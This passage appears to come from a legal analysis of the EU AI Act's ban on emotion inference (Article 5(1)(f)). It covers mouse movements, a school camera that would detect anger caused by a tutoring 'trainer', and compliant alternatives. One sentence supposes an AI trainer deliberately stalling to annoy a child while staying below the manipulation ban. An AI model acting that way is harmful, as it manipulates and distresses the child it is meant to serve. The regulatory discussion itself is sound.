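Mouse movements and response times are harder to classify. Mouse movements resemble keystroke patterns, while the time between two chess moves reveals less about a person's body. Even so, a program that inferred anger from click rhythm could come close to falling under the ban. Systems outside Article 5(1)(f) must still comply with data-protection law.

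A school might want a camera to warn a teacher when an error-seeking trainer is making a child angry, or to cut the trainer's reward. The ban on inferring emotions would probably prevent this, even though the purpose is to protect the child. But a trainer that annoyed the same child by stalling, without using a camera, would not break that ban, and might cause too little harm to break the ban on manipulation.

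The developer could argue that preventing distress is a safety reason, but that argument is risky without a clear ruling. A school has safer options that do not read emotions from pupils' faces or bodies, such as settled-state scoring, limits on chat and timing, and tests before and after play.
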